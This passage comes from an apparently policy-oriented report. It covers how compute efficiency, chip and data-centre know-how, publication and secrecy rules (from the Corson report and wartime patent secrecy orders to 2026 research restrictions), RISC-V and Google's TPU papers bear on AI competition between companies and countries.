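Developers can also reduce the number of chips they need. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A follower's supply of chips can grow at the same time. Epoch AI find that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

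The table uses these rates to give a rough estimate of how long a follower with less compute would need to match the model the leader can train today, if the eight-month halving continues.

| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Better methods only | Better methods, and 2.5 times more compute each year |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 16 months | 9 months |
| A tenth | 27 months | 14 months |
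| A hundredth | 53 months | 28 months |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays 14 months behind indefinitely if it uses the same methods and its compute grows just as fast. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better methods let more developers reach any given capability, but also let the largest developers go further with the compute they have, so the leaders will usually reach new capabilities first.

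The leaders may even gain more than followers from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the improvement between 2012 and 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Small models improved much more slowly than the eight-month figure suggests. If that is still true, the table overstates the prospects of a follower with a hundredth of the compute.

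Z.AI, a Beijing developer, says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), match models with two to three trillion. That saves a lot of compute, but Z.AI's engineers evidently still want a larger model. The company had planned one with about 3 trillion parameters for November, and the new limits on renting compute could delay it until 2027.

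A follower has the advantage of being able to copy the leader. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which saves some of the work of finding out how to produce them. This may explain ChinaTalk's view that the gap in capability is narrower than the gap in compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months. But American developers have become better at blocking distillation, and Reuters' sources say this has slowed Z.AI and Moonshot. Part of the delay that people now attribute to chip controls may therefore come from the blocking of distillation.

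Efficiency gains therefore weaken the case for controlling compute less when a government only wants to keep its developers ahead than when it wants to keep everyone else below a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to find serious software flaws. In the second case, a compute deficit delays others by only a year or two.

### Who still needs the knowledge

Companies that can buy chips freely, such as Anthropic and SpaceXAI, would gain little from a stolen copy of Nvidia's layouts, because production for Nvidia's customers already uses most of the foundry and memory capacity needed to make the chips. Money, electricity and their place in the queue for chips limit these companies.

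Small groups can't use hardware knowledge, because even with the complete recipe for a 3-nanometre process, a university laboratory or a criminal gang would still need a factory costing tens of billions of dollars. But they can rent computing power. Running 760 H100s for three months at 40% of their peak speed provides about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 has halved every eight months since then, a competent group could now train a model of that quality on the same cluster in about two weeks. Secrecy about chips doesn't prevent this, and the November rule allows even a Chinese company to do it.

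That leaves states that want a supply of accelerators nobody else can cut off, of which China is by far the most important. They can't count on buying or renting, because both depend on foreign permission. The only routes left in the delay formula are licensing, hiring or stealing, and reinvention, and better protection of hardware knowledge could make those take years longer. If Beijing really left hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong, it seems willing to give up compute for independence.

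Protecting the knowledge delays China's independence in chips but doesn't necessarily delay its next frontier model. Up to November 2026, Chinese developers trained competitive models largely on chips that China couldn't make. If the United States enforces the new rule and catches more smugglers, these developers will have to rely more on domestic accelerators, and what Huawei, SMIC and CXMT know will matter much more to them.

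## Whether knowledge of building AI data centres can be kept secret

A developer that obtains 100,000 accelerators, whether from Nvidia or Huawei, still has to make them work as one machine. The systems know-how this takes is probably the hardest kind of hardware knowledge to keep secret, because the companies that have it, several of them Chinese, publish so much of it.

### Why a large cluster is hard to run

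Training is a long series of short steps, and all the accelerators have to exchange results over the network before any can start the next step. A step took about 20 seconds when DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, as Zhao, Deng and colleagues report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025).

The network has to carry these exchanges at a reasonable price. Two layers of 64-port switches can connect 2,048 GPUs. A third layer raises the limit to 65,536, but also raises the network cost per GPU from about $4,400 to $7,500. DeepSeek instead built eight separate two-layer networks and connected each of the eight GPUs in a server to a different one. This design can connect up to 16,384 GPUs at the two-layer price, but data crossing from one network to another first has to pass between GPUs inside a server, which adds delay.

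Most clusters also run many jobs at once, and the scheduler has to find each job a group of closely connected accelerators. A job may be unable to use free accelerators that are scattered across several groups. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei simulated this using its own production records. When jobs needed blocks of about ten accelerators, the scheduler could fill over 94% of a 384-accelerator system but less than 91% of a 224-accelerator one.

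Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat. A rack of 72 GPUs produces more heat than fans alone can remove, so pumps push coolant through plates on the chips and a heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's water. Racks may draw more than 500 kilowatts each before 2030, according to Converge Digest's *Google pushes 1 MW AI rack power architecture and liquid cooling blueprint*.

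The pauses in training can also disrupt the power grid. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can drop close to idle while it exchanges results. Because all the GPUs pause together, a site's demand can swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, found these swings concentrated at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second, close to the natural frequencies of some turbines and long transmission lines. Repeated swings at a turbine's natural frequency can build up vibrations that damage its shaft. In 2019 a faulty power station in Florida set off grid oscillations of about 200 megawatts. Those did no serious harm, but a large training job could cause much bigger ones.

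### How often a cluster fails

If each chip runs for *T* hours on average before a fault, and any fault stops the whole job, a job on *N* chips stops about every *T*/*N* hours.

Meta's training run for Llama 3 gives a realistic value for *T*, the average time a chip runs between failures. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. That makes *T* about 51,000 hours, or nearly six years, if network and software faults are counted as chip failures. At the same rate, a job on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, and a job on all 550,000 chips that Musk says are running at Colossus 2 would stop every five or six minutes.

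After each stop the operator loses the time it takes to restart, *R*, and the work done since the last saved copy of the model. If the system saves a copy every *C* hours, it loses *C*/2 of work on average:

*useful share of time* ≈ (*T*/*N* − *C*/2) ÷ (*T*/*N* + *R*)

The table applies this to a training run that would take 60 days if nothing ever failed.

| Chips | Time between failures | Copy every 20 minutes, restart in 10 | Copy every 4 minutes, restart in 2 |
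|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51 hours | 60 days | 60 days |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 67 days | 61 days |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 119 days | 68 days |

How well the operator handles failures hardly matters at 1,000 chips, but at 100,000 it determines whether the training run takes just over two months or nearly four.

Restarting in ten minutes is already good. According to *FFTrainer* (2025), Nvidia's communication software waits ten minutes by default before it treats a GPU that has stopped responding as failed, and setting up the connections among 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds. Saving copies more often is also difficult, because they are very large and the storage network is often slow. The table leaves out the time spent saving them.

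It also leaves out faults that don't stop the job. Congestion that slows training lasts 72 minutes on average, according to measurements cited in *MCCL* (2026). Worse, a chip can produce wrong numbers without any error message. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026).

### What companies have published

Huawei's paper on CloudMatrix384, its main system for large AI models in 2025, gives enough detail to sketch the wiring. The system joins 384 Ascend 910 accelerators and 192 ordinary processors in 16 racks, four of which hold only switches. Huawei lists the switch chips and their ports, explains what each of three networks carries, and describes the software from the drivers up. It even reports that the data rate per chip falls noticeably in some exchanges as more chips take part. But the tests cover running a finished model, not training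 one, and the hardware description omits failure rates, power use, cooling design and price. A second paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), adds details of the software Huawei uses to serve customers.

DeepSeek disclosed its network layout, its costs and how efficiently its chips worked. Zhao and colleagues list the kinds of failure that threaten a long training run, such as broken links and undetected memory errors, but don't say how often DeepSeek had them. They also say that DeepSeek connected just over 2,000 GPUs to a network designed for 16,384, because of "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek evidently knew how to design a bigger network than it could fill, though nobody had tested that network at full size.

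The power paper is unusual because Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia wrote it together. It includes power measurements from a real training job and compares three remedies:

- Software called Firefly gives a GPU pointless multiplications whenever its power use drops. This slowed training by less than 5%, but it wastes energy and ties up ordinary processors.
- Nvidia's GB200 can keep its own power use above a set floor. With the floor at 90% of the maximum, a simulated training job used 10.5% more energy.
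- Energy storage in each rack charges during the pauses and discharges during the calculations. It wastes little energy, but it costs more and takes up space.

Choukse and colleagues recommend combining energy storage in the racks with power smoothing on the GPUs. They don't name the sites they measured or give any particular utility's limits. Other engineers could still use the work, and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) builds on it.

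Companies release data-centre hardware designs through the Open Compute Project, an industry group. In 2024 Nvidia contributed the designs of its GB200 rack and the liquid-cooled trays inside it, according to its developer blog. Google has released the full specification of Deschutes, its liquid-cooling unit (Converge Digest, *Google Expands OCP Contributions with Project Deschutes*). Meta contributed Clemente, a computing tray that holds two Nvidia GB300 modules (AAP, *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision*). A newcomer could have a factory build these racks and cooling units, but would still need the chips and the knowledge of how to run a thousand racks as one cluster, which the designs don't include.

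### Why they publish

Publishing a design can create suppliers for it. Google, Meta and Microsoft are standardising a 400-volt power system for racks, partly to buy parts from the electric-car industry. The Open Compute Project says that shared specifications halve cost and time to market (Converge Digest, *Open Compute Project Summit 2025*). The project is a trade group promoting its own work, but competition among several manufacturers to make the same cooling unit should lower its price.

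Publishing also helps companies sell chips. Nvidia earns its money mainly from GPUs, so it benefits when anyone can build the racks cheaply. It has also used the power paper to promote the smoothing feature in its GB200 (Nvidia's developer blog). Huawei has to persuade developers who are used to CUDA that its accelerators work, and it uses its paper to explain how to move their programs across. DeepSeek makes no chips, but it uses much of its paper to ask chipmakers for features it wants.

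Recruitment is probably another reason companies publish. Good engineers like to put their names on their work, and a company that forbids this may lose them to one that doesn't. None of these papers gives recruitment as a motive, so it's hard to tell how much it matters.

### What stays private and how much it is worth

Companies mostly keep the details of their own clusters secret. These include logs of which parts failed and when, the software that detects and replaces failing chips, and exact plans of the cabling, power and cooling. Some of the documents Ding took from Google described cluster software of this kind. Rivals can't use published average failure rates to work out which batch of cables to avoid.

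Skill at handling failures can greatly increase the work a cluster does. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a survey which found that Meta spent 56% of the time dealing with failures when it trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, leaving at most 44% for useful work. For Llama 3, Meta got useful work out of more than 90% of the time on a much larger cluster. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Raising the share of useful time from 44% to 97% more than doubles the work done by the same chips, but raising it from 90% to 97% adds only 8%.

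Utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, varies as well. ByteDance reported 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs and DeepSeek about 44% on 2,048. Some of that gap exists because DeepSeek's model sends more data between chips. Even if all of it came from better know-how, ByteDance would get only 26% more useful arithmetic from each chip. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so 26% is roughly three months' growth.

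Build times differ more than utilisation does. Large AI data centres take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). SpaceXAI had its first 110,000 chips running at Colossus 2 eight months after workers began clearing the land. At Horinger, Huawei took 20 months to open a first building with about a fourteenth of those chips' computing power, based on Epoch AI's timeline. A year's head start is worth more than a few points of utilisation. But a builder also needs chips, permits and a power supply, so these figures don't show how much of Huawei's extra year was due to a lack of know-how.

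Private know-how probably matters most at the largest sites. The detailed failure figures come from clusters of up to about 16,000 GPUs, but the biggest sites now hold hundreds of thousands. The table above shows how quickly the penalty for slow restarts grows with cluster size. An operator that has learned to run 100,000 chips smoothly may therefore have an advantage over one that has only read about smaller clusters.

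Secrecy probably couldn't keep this advantage from China for long. ByteDance's published results are as good as Meta's, and China has proposed its own export controls on cluster technology. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could already train on Nvidia's, so the obstacle was probably immature software for Huawei's chips, a problem American companies couldn't have taught it to solve.

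### What outsiders can see

A data centre's owner can hide how it works much more easily than how big it is. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for three things that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It then estimates the power of the computing hardware from the cooling equipment, as it did at Horinger. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

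*computing power use* = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

Images of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used its model to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these details. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which equals about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion.

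Few estimates are that close. Where Epoch AI could compare its model's estimate with another figure, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

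American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the applications often name the owner and sometimes include blueprints. At Horinger, Epoch AI relied partly on a local government announcement that a building had passed an inspection. It also took blurred fan blades, water vapour and parked cars as signs that buildings were operating.

Tracking AI data centres from outside misses a good deal. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, and small sites are easy to overlook. The contracts that would show which developer uses a site are often secret. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal too little about the number and type of chips. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data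 Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study published by the Federation of American Scientists, accepts that nobody can see a GPU from space, but finds the images good enough for rough estimates of capacity and for checking companies' announcements, which didn't always match activity on the ground.

### Security and local secrecy agreements

Security is a good reason to restrict detailed facility plans. A satellite image shows where the substation is, but an electrical drawing may show a saboteur which single transformer or pump a whole building depends on. Grid data can be sensitive too. Choukse and colleagues want utilities to publish the frequencies at which their equipment resonates, so that data-centre operators can avoid them. Someone who took control of a large cluster might use the same figures to cause damage, so it would be safer for utilities to give them only to operators.

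Most of the secrecy that developers ask of local governments is commercial and has little to do with sabotage. Developers ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) while they are still choosing a site. In Virginia, researchers found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 data-centre projects, according to WLRN's *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (2026). The agreements hide the project from competing towns and from landowners who might raise their prices, a risk that Minnesota's Chamber of Commerce stressed when it objected to a proposed ban (FOX 9, *Minnesota data centers*). Developers also want to protect their tenants' names, their financing and their engineering plans, some of which may contain trade secrets (Saxena, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, 2026).

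The objection to non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) is that residents find out about data centres too late. At least five state senators and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed NDAs for a $3.6 billion data centre in Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people. Some residents say they learned of the project only when they could no longer stop it. Boondoggle's *The Secret Cost of Data Centers* reports that the public in Tucson, Arizona, discovered Amazon was behind "Project Blue" because an official sent a journalist the wrong document. The city council then voted unanimously against the project. Free-speech advocates also say that such agreements conflict with public-records laws (Huangpu, 2026, *Data Center Developers Are Pushing Pa. Government Officials to Sign Secrecy Agreements*).

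Companies have begun promising to stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft did so in March 2026, Amazon in October and OpenAI in November. Pennsylvania's governor banned NDAs in August for data-centre projects at the agencies he oversees. The companies' promises don't always bind their partners. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still depends on two confidentiality agreements that OpenAI's partners signed with a state agency.

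The objectors have the better case on most of what these agreements cover. A town can't judge a tax break without knowing who gets it and how much water and power the site will use, and that information doesn't help anyone train a model. Hiding it does little to stop foreign governments, which have their own satellites, but it does hinder residents and independent researchers, who depend on public documents. Officials could publish the owner, the power and water use and the tax terms before they vote, and still keep the electrical drawings confidential.

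## What secrecy costs research, and what publication gives away

While secrecy about a data centre mostly burdens its neighbours, secrecy about technology can also burden researchers, who can't build on results they never see. American officials and scientists began arguing seriously about this burden on research in the early 1980s, when some officials wanted tighter controls on scientific communication because it was helping the Soviet Union.

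### From the Corson report to the rules of 2026

*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report, found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities or open publication. A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, wrote the report at the request of the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation. The panel concluded that controls would slow American research and the training of engineers, and couldn't protect information for long because it leaked through so many channels. It therefore preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead through better work, to security by secrecy.

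It would have restricted university research only where a technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between the basic science and its application.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
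- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

If a technology met all four criteria but didn't justify classification, it fell into a grey area. The panel's example was campus research on integrated circuits that merges into process technology. For such work, the government could keep nationals of certain countries off a project it funded and take 60 days to comment on a manuscript, but the researchers would keep the right to publish. Like Bucy's task force, the panel worried most about the know-how people gain by working on a project for a long time.

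Much academic research on accelerators would fail the fourth condition today, because China also produces it. A recipe for making gate-all-around transistors might meet all four conditions, but universities rarely have such recipes.

President Reagan adopted the panel's general approach in NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, federally funded fundamental research stays unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wants to control the results has to classify them, and it must consider whether to do so before it awards the grant. The directive's definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research and industrial design and production, so its openness policy doesn't cover Nvidia's chip layouts or TSMC's manufacturing recipes. The directive also allows restrictions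 set by Congress in law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive.

The directive is still in force, and export law has a matching exclusion for fundamental research. But Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* says the directive's premise, that openness is an advantage and not a weakness, is under pressure. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, still uses the 1985 definition in its *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026). It also refuses to fund fundamental research in collaboration with organisations on any of 13 government lists, including the Entity List.

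Congress has written part of this ban into law, for foreign institutions on a list that the department keeps under section 1286 of a 2018 defence act. The list had 130 entries in August 2026, most of them Chinese, after a July expansion that added prominent civilian universities. On 17 August the department gave 30 American universities two weeks to audit their foreign collaborations, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). The American Council on Education objected that the demand implied wrongdoing without evidence.

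NSF announced a similar ban in July in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* (2026). It received more than 3,000 comments on the draft grant rules that would contain the ban, and revised the rules in October. FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, thanked NSF for tying the ban to named lists and for protecting open international conferences. The rules were still a proposal on 4 December, when *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reported warnings that they could discourage collaborations that benefit the United States.

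These rules limit whom researchers work with but leave them free to publish. A professor with Pentagon money can't plan a project with Huawei, but she can publish a new accelerator architecture that Huawei's engineers can read. This makes sense if people learn more by working together than by reading, as Collins found with lasers. Congress considered going further with an amendment that would have required universities to track some researchers after they left and report later work with certain foreign organisations, but it didn't pass.

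The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, promises to keep research open and also calls for automated vetting of grant proposals. It favours recruiting foreign scientists in critical fields. Graham (2026), in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, contrasts this with the previous year's security strategy, which described global talent as undercutting American workers.

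### Eleven thousand secret patents

The best evidence on how secrecy affects invention comes from the Second World War. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order applicants to keep an invention secret, and withhold the patent, if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. From 1941 an applicant who disclosed an invention under such an order risked two years in prison. According to Gross (2022), *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the office issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. They covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all of them at once.

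Officials had picked out the more important inventions, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross, an economist at Duke University, used the common end date instead. Secrecy delayed the average patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years, but had little effect on one filed in 1945. He compared the two groups by how often later patents cited them, which is a common measure of whether anyone built on an invention:

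*effect of shorter secrecy* = (secret − ordinary patents, filed in 1945) − (secret − ordinary patents, filed in 1940)

Each bracket compares patents in the same technical class, so the subtraction removes any advantage that secret patents had in both years. This works only if officials didn't change their standards during the war, and Gross found little sign that they did.

For companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940. The gap was largest in citations from inventions three to four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions never appeared, but that the original ideas weren't permanently lost. Patents that officials reviewed and left public show no such pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy was the cause.

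Companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected field, an effect that lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies. Some may have kept inventing but held the results as trade secrets, which patent records can't show. Gross also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new terms that had first appeared in patent titles. Almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were as common as terms from other patents.

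The secrecy orders did keep inventions out of print. New words from the titles of secret patents were no more common than other new words until 1945, when their use jumped in books and in the text of other patents. But this comparison only measures publication, so it can't detect espionage such as Klaus Fuchs's. Gross also left out the patents of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

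Only some of these results apply to chips. A secrecy order could stop a company from selling its invention, but Nvidia keeps its chip layouts secret and still sells the chips. Ordinary trade secrecy therefore doesn't cause the commercial losses that Gross found, though a government ban on publishing chip inventions might. The loss of follow-on work is more relevant, because outsiders can't improve a design they can't see, whether a company or a government keeps it secret.

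Gross found no loss of citations for companies with government research contracts, which could get permission to share secret inventions with approved partners. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys similarly share a lot of information under confidentiality agreements. If the comparison holds, secrecy does little harm to these companies and mainly hurts universities and start-ups that have no such agreements.

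The Patent Office still issues secrecy orders, but it issued only 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, or about one for every 5,000 applications. In 2012 it asked for comments on whether to extend the orders to inventions that matter for economic security. Companies and lawyers objected that this would discourage research and deprive inventors of technical information. Those objections would apply strongly to chips, because a two-year delay is about as long as a product generation.

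### Scientists who left or stayed away

Efforts to protect secrets can also drive people away. The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin over matters such as undeclared ties to Chinese institutions. It openly investigated about 150 academics and prosecuted some two dozen. Police arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later, but by then MIT had closed his laboratory and his research group had broken up. The department stopped using the name "China Initiative" in early 2022.

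Xie and colleagues traced scientists' moves through the affiliations on 2.3 million papers. By 2018, the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning to China each year was three to five times its 2005–2010 level. In 2021 it reached five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, reports in its summary of the published version that departures from the United States rose 75% after the China Initiative began, and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The initiative can't explain all of this, because departures were rising before it began and China was offering researchers money and prestige.

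The same team surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Of these, 61% had thought about leaving the country, though very few did leave. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The researchers warn that frightened people were probably more likely to respond, which would exaggerate the effect.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) has a better method for separating the effect of political tension from earlier trends. It uses detailed CVs and publication records to compare how different groups' careers changed over the same period. Ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4% less likely to stay after graduating. The output of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8–11%. Flynn and colleagues attribute this to perceived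 hostility as well as to formal policy.

Together, those percentages imply a loss of about 18% of the Chinese researchers who would otherwise have stayed in the United States. Suppose 1,000 Chinese students would have started American doctorates in calmer times. Xie and colleagues report that about 87% of Chinese graduates with science and engineering doctorates have stayed, which would give 870 researchers. With 15% fewer entrants, each 4% less likely to stay, the number falls to about 710. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover slightly different groups and not everyone who starts a doctorate finishes it.

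None of these studies covers chip engineers separately, though some of the people who left matter for AI. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to China and now heads Peking University's AI institute. The studies also measure the effect of suspicion rather than of restricting access to files. Google can limit who opens a TPU specification without making Chinese graduates feel unwelcome. Rules based on an engineer's nationality are closer to what the studies measured, so the findings support BIS's decision not to require licences for Chinese engineers who read accelerator documents in California.

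### RISC-V

RISC-V is the hardest case for anyone who wants to restrict open chip technology, because both American and Chinese companies depend on it. It is an instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. The standard specifies, for example, which pattern of 32 ones and zeros makes the processor add two numbers, but not how to build the circuit that adds them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began it in 2010. A Swiss association now maintains it, and anyone may use it without paying a licence fee.

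| What a RISC-V chip needs | Is it open? |
|---|---|
| Instruction set | Yes |
| Logic code for the processor core | Sometimes: Berkeley's Rocket and China's XiangShan are open, but many commercial cores aren't |
| Circuits for AI arithmetic | Mostly private |
| Basic software, such as compilers | Largely open, but with nothing as mature as CUDA for AI |
| Layout and manufacturing recipes | Almost never for advanced chips |

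In October 2023 members of Congress from both parties told Reuters that China was using RISC-V to get around American controls. Representative Michael McCaul wanted Americans to need an export licence before working on RISC-V with Chinese organisations. A month later 18 lawmakers asked the Commerce Department what it planned to do. In April 2024 the department said it was reviewing the risks, and it doesn't seem to have imposed a restriction since.

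The lawmakers had a point, because open technology evidently gave Alibaba a way around a licence it couldn't get. Processor designers who don't use RISC-V usually license cores from the British company Arm, and governments can block those licences. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm wouldn't sell its fastest server cores to Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse permission. Alibaba has since designed its own RISC-V server processors, including the C930 in 2025 and the C950, which it introduced in March 2026 for running AI agents.

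Calista Redmond, then head of the RISC-V association, replied that RISC-V is a published standard like Ethernet or USB, and that restricting it would cut companies off from customers and talent worldwide. American companies also rely on it. Nvidia puts 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores in each of its GPUs to handle tasks such as power management and security. If American engineers left the shared project, Chinese engineers could keep using everything already published and would have more influence over the next version.

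RISC-V matters much less for training frontier models than the debate in Congress suggested. Some Chinese AI chips use it. In 2021 engineers at the start-up Stream Computing described an accelerator with 32 RISC-V-based cores and a peak of 256 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of about 2,000, compared with 15,800 for an H100. But Huawei's Ascend chips, China's most important domestic accelerators, do their arithmetic with an instruction set that Huawei designed, so a ban on RISC-V wouldn't have stopped Huawei from making them. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit a RISC-V accelerator as much as an Ascend chip. Restricting RISC-V might delay Chinese server processors a little, at a real cost to American companies, but it would hardly delay a Chinese training run.

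### Google's papers on its TPUs

Google has taken a middle course by using each TPU privately for a while and then publishing a detailed paper about it.

| Chip | In use from | Detailed paper | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v1 | 2015 | 2017 | 2 |
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 2020 | 3 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 2020 | 2 |
| TPU v4i | 2020 | 2021 | 1 |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 2023 | 3 |

The first paper, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, explains the chip's main idea, a grid of 256 by 256 small units. Each unit multiplies two 8-bit numbers, adds the result to a running total and passes data to its neighbour, so the chip does not have to access memory constantly. The 65,536 units run 700 million times a second, and each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, so the peak is about 92 trillion operations a second. The paper also describes the memory, the main instructions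 and how fast the chip ran six of Google's models.

A good university group could build a small working version of Google's chip from the paper. Berkeley's open-source Gemmini project generates circuits of the same general kind. But a reader couldn't manufacture the chip itself, because the paper contains no logic code, tests or layout. Google has also kept private the part of its compiler that turns a model into TPU instructions. A company that started from the paper would still have to do most of the design work.

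The v4 paper reveals more about systems. It explains how Google connects 4,096 chips through optical switches, which redirect light with tiny mirrors and can route around a broken machine. It also reports that these switches account for less than 5% of the system's cost. A rival would learn that the approach works and is affordable, which might settle an argument among its engineers, but it would still have to obtain such switches and write the software that controls them.

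The delay before publication protected Google for about as long as the chip was new. By the end of 2023, anyone could read about v4, but Google was already renting out v5 chips. Linwei Ding copied his documents before or just as the v4 paper came out, so some of what he took about v4 probably stopped being secret soon after. The v6 specifications he took would have stayed valuable longer, because Google didn't announce that chip until May 2024.

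### Dead ends and guarded engineering

Critics of openness can point out that even an old paper saves a rival from repeating mistakes. The first TPU paper reports that slow memory limited the chip's performance, and that the faster memory used in a GPU of the time would have tripled its useful speed. In 2021 Google's engineers published *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i*, which explains what they want other designers to know. A company designing its first accelerator could avoid an expensive error by reading either paper, even without copying Google's circuits.

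Withholding a result can also keep a rival from discovering a mistake. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's group in New York found that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor, and the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded the group not to publish. The following year Walther Bothe in Germany tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The German programme relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, because another German physicist had suspected the impurity and the army thought pure graphite too expensive. But a published American measurement would have made Bothe's mistake much easier to spot.

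Chip companies are less able to do this. A rival can buy an accelerator, or at least test one, and see that it works. The ideas behind accelerator design are also mostly public and sometimes decades old. Google's grid of multipliers is a systolic array, which H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978. If they had kept it secret, Google might have had to invent it. The leading companies also benefit from openness, and they have the engineers and foundry capacity to use a new idea first.

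A stronger version of the critics' case is that a field can publish its science and guard its engineering. Chipmakers already do this when they present new transistors at conferences, giving measurements of size and speed but leaving out the manufacturing recipes. NSDD-189 makes nearly the same distinction. In one sense this has worked well for fifty years, since chips improved enormously while the recipes stayed secret.

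Secrecy still hinders research. A university has to sign a confidentiality agreement to get a foundry's process design kit. Researchers then can't publish a complete layout, so others can't check or extend their work, and students without access practise on kits for imaginary factories. In 2020 Google and the American foundry SkyWater released a free kit for a 130-nanometre process, which dates from around 2001. Students and hobbyists have used it to make real chips whose every detail is public. An open kit for a process that old gives a country like China nothing it lacks, and foundries could release kits for other outdated processes at little risk.

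## Effects on competition between companies and between countries

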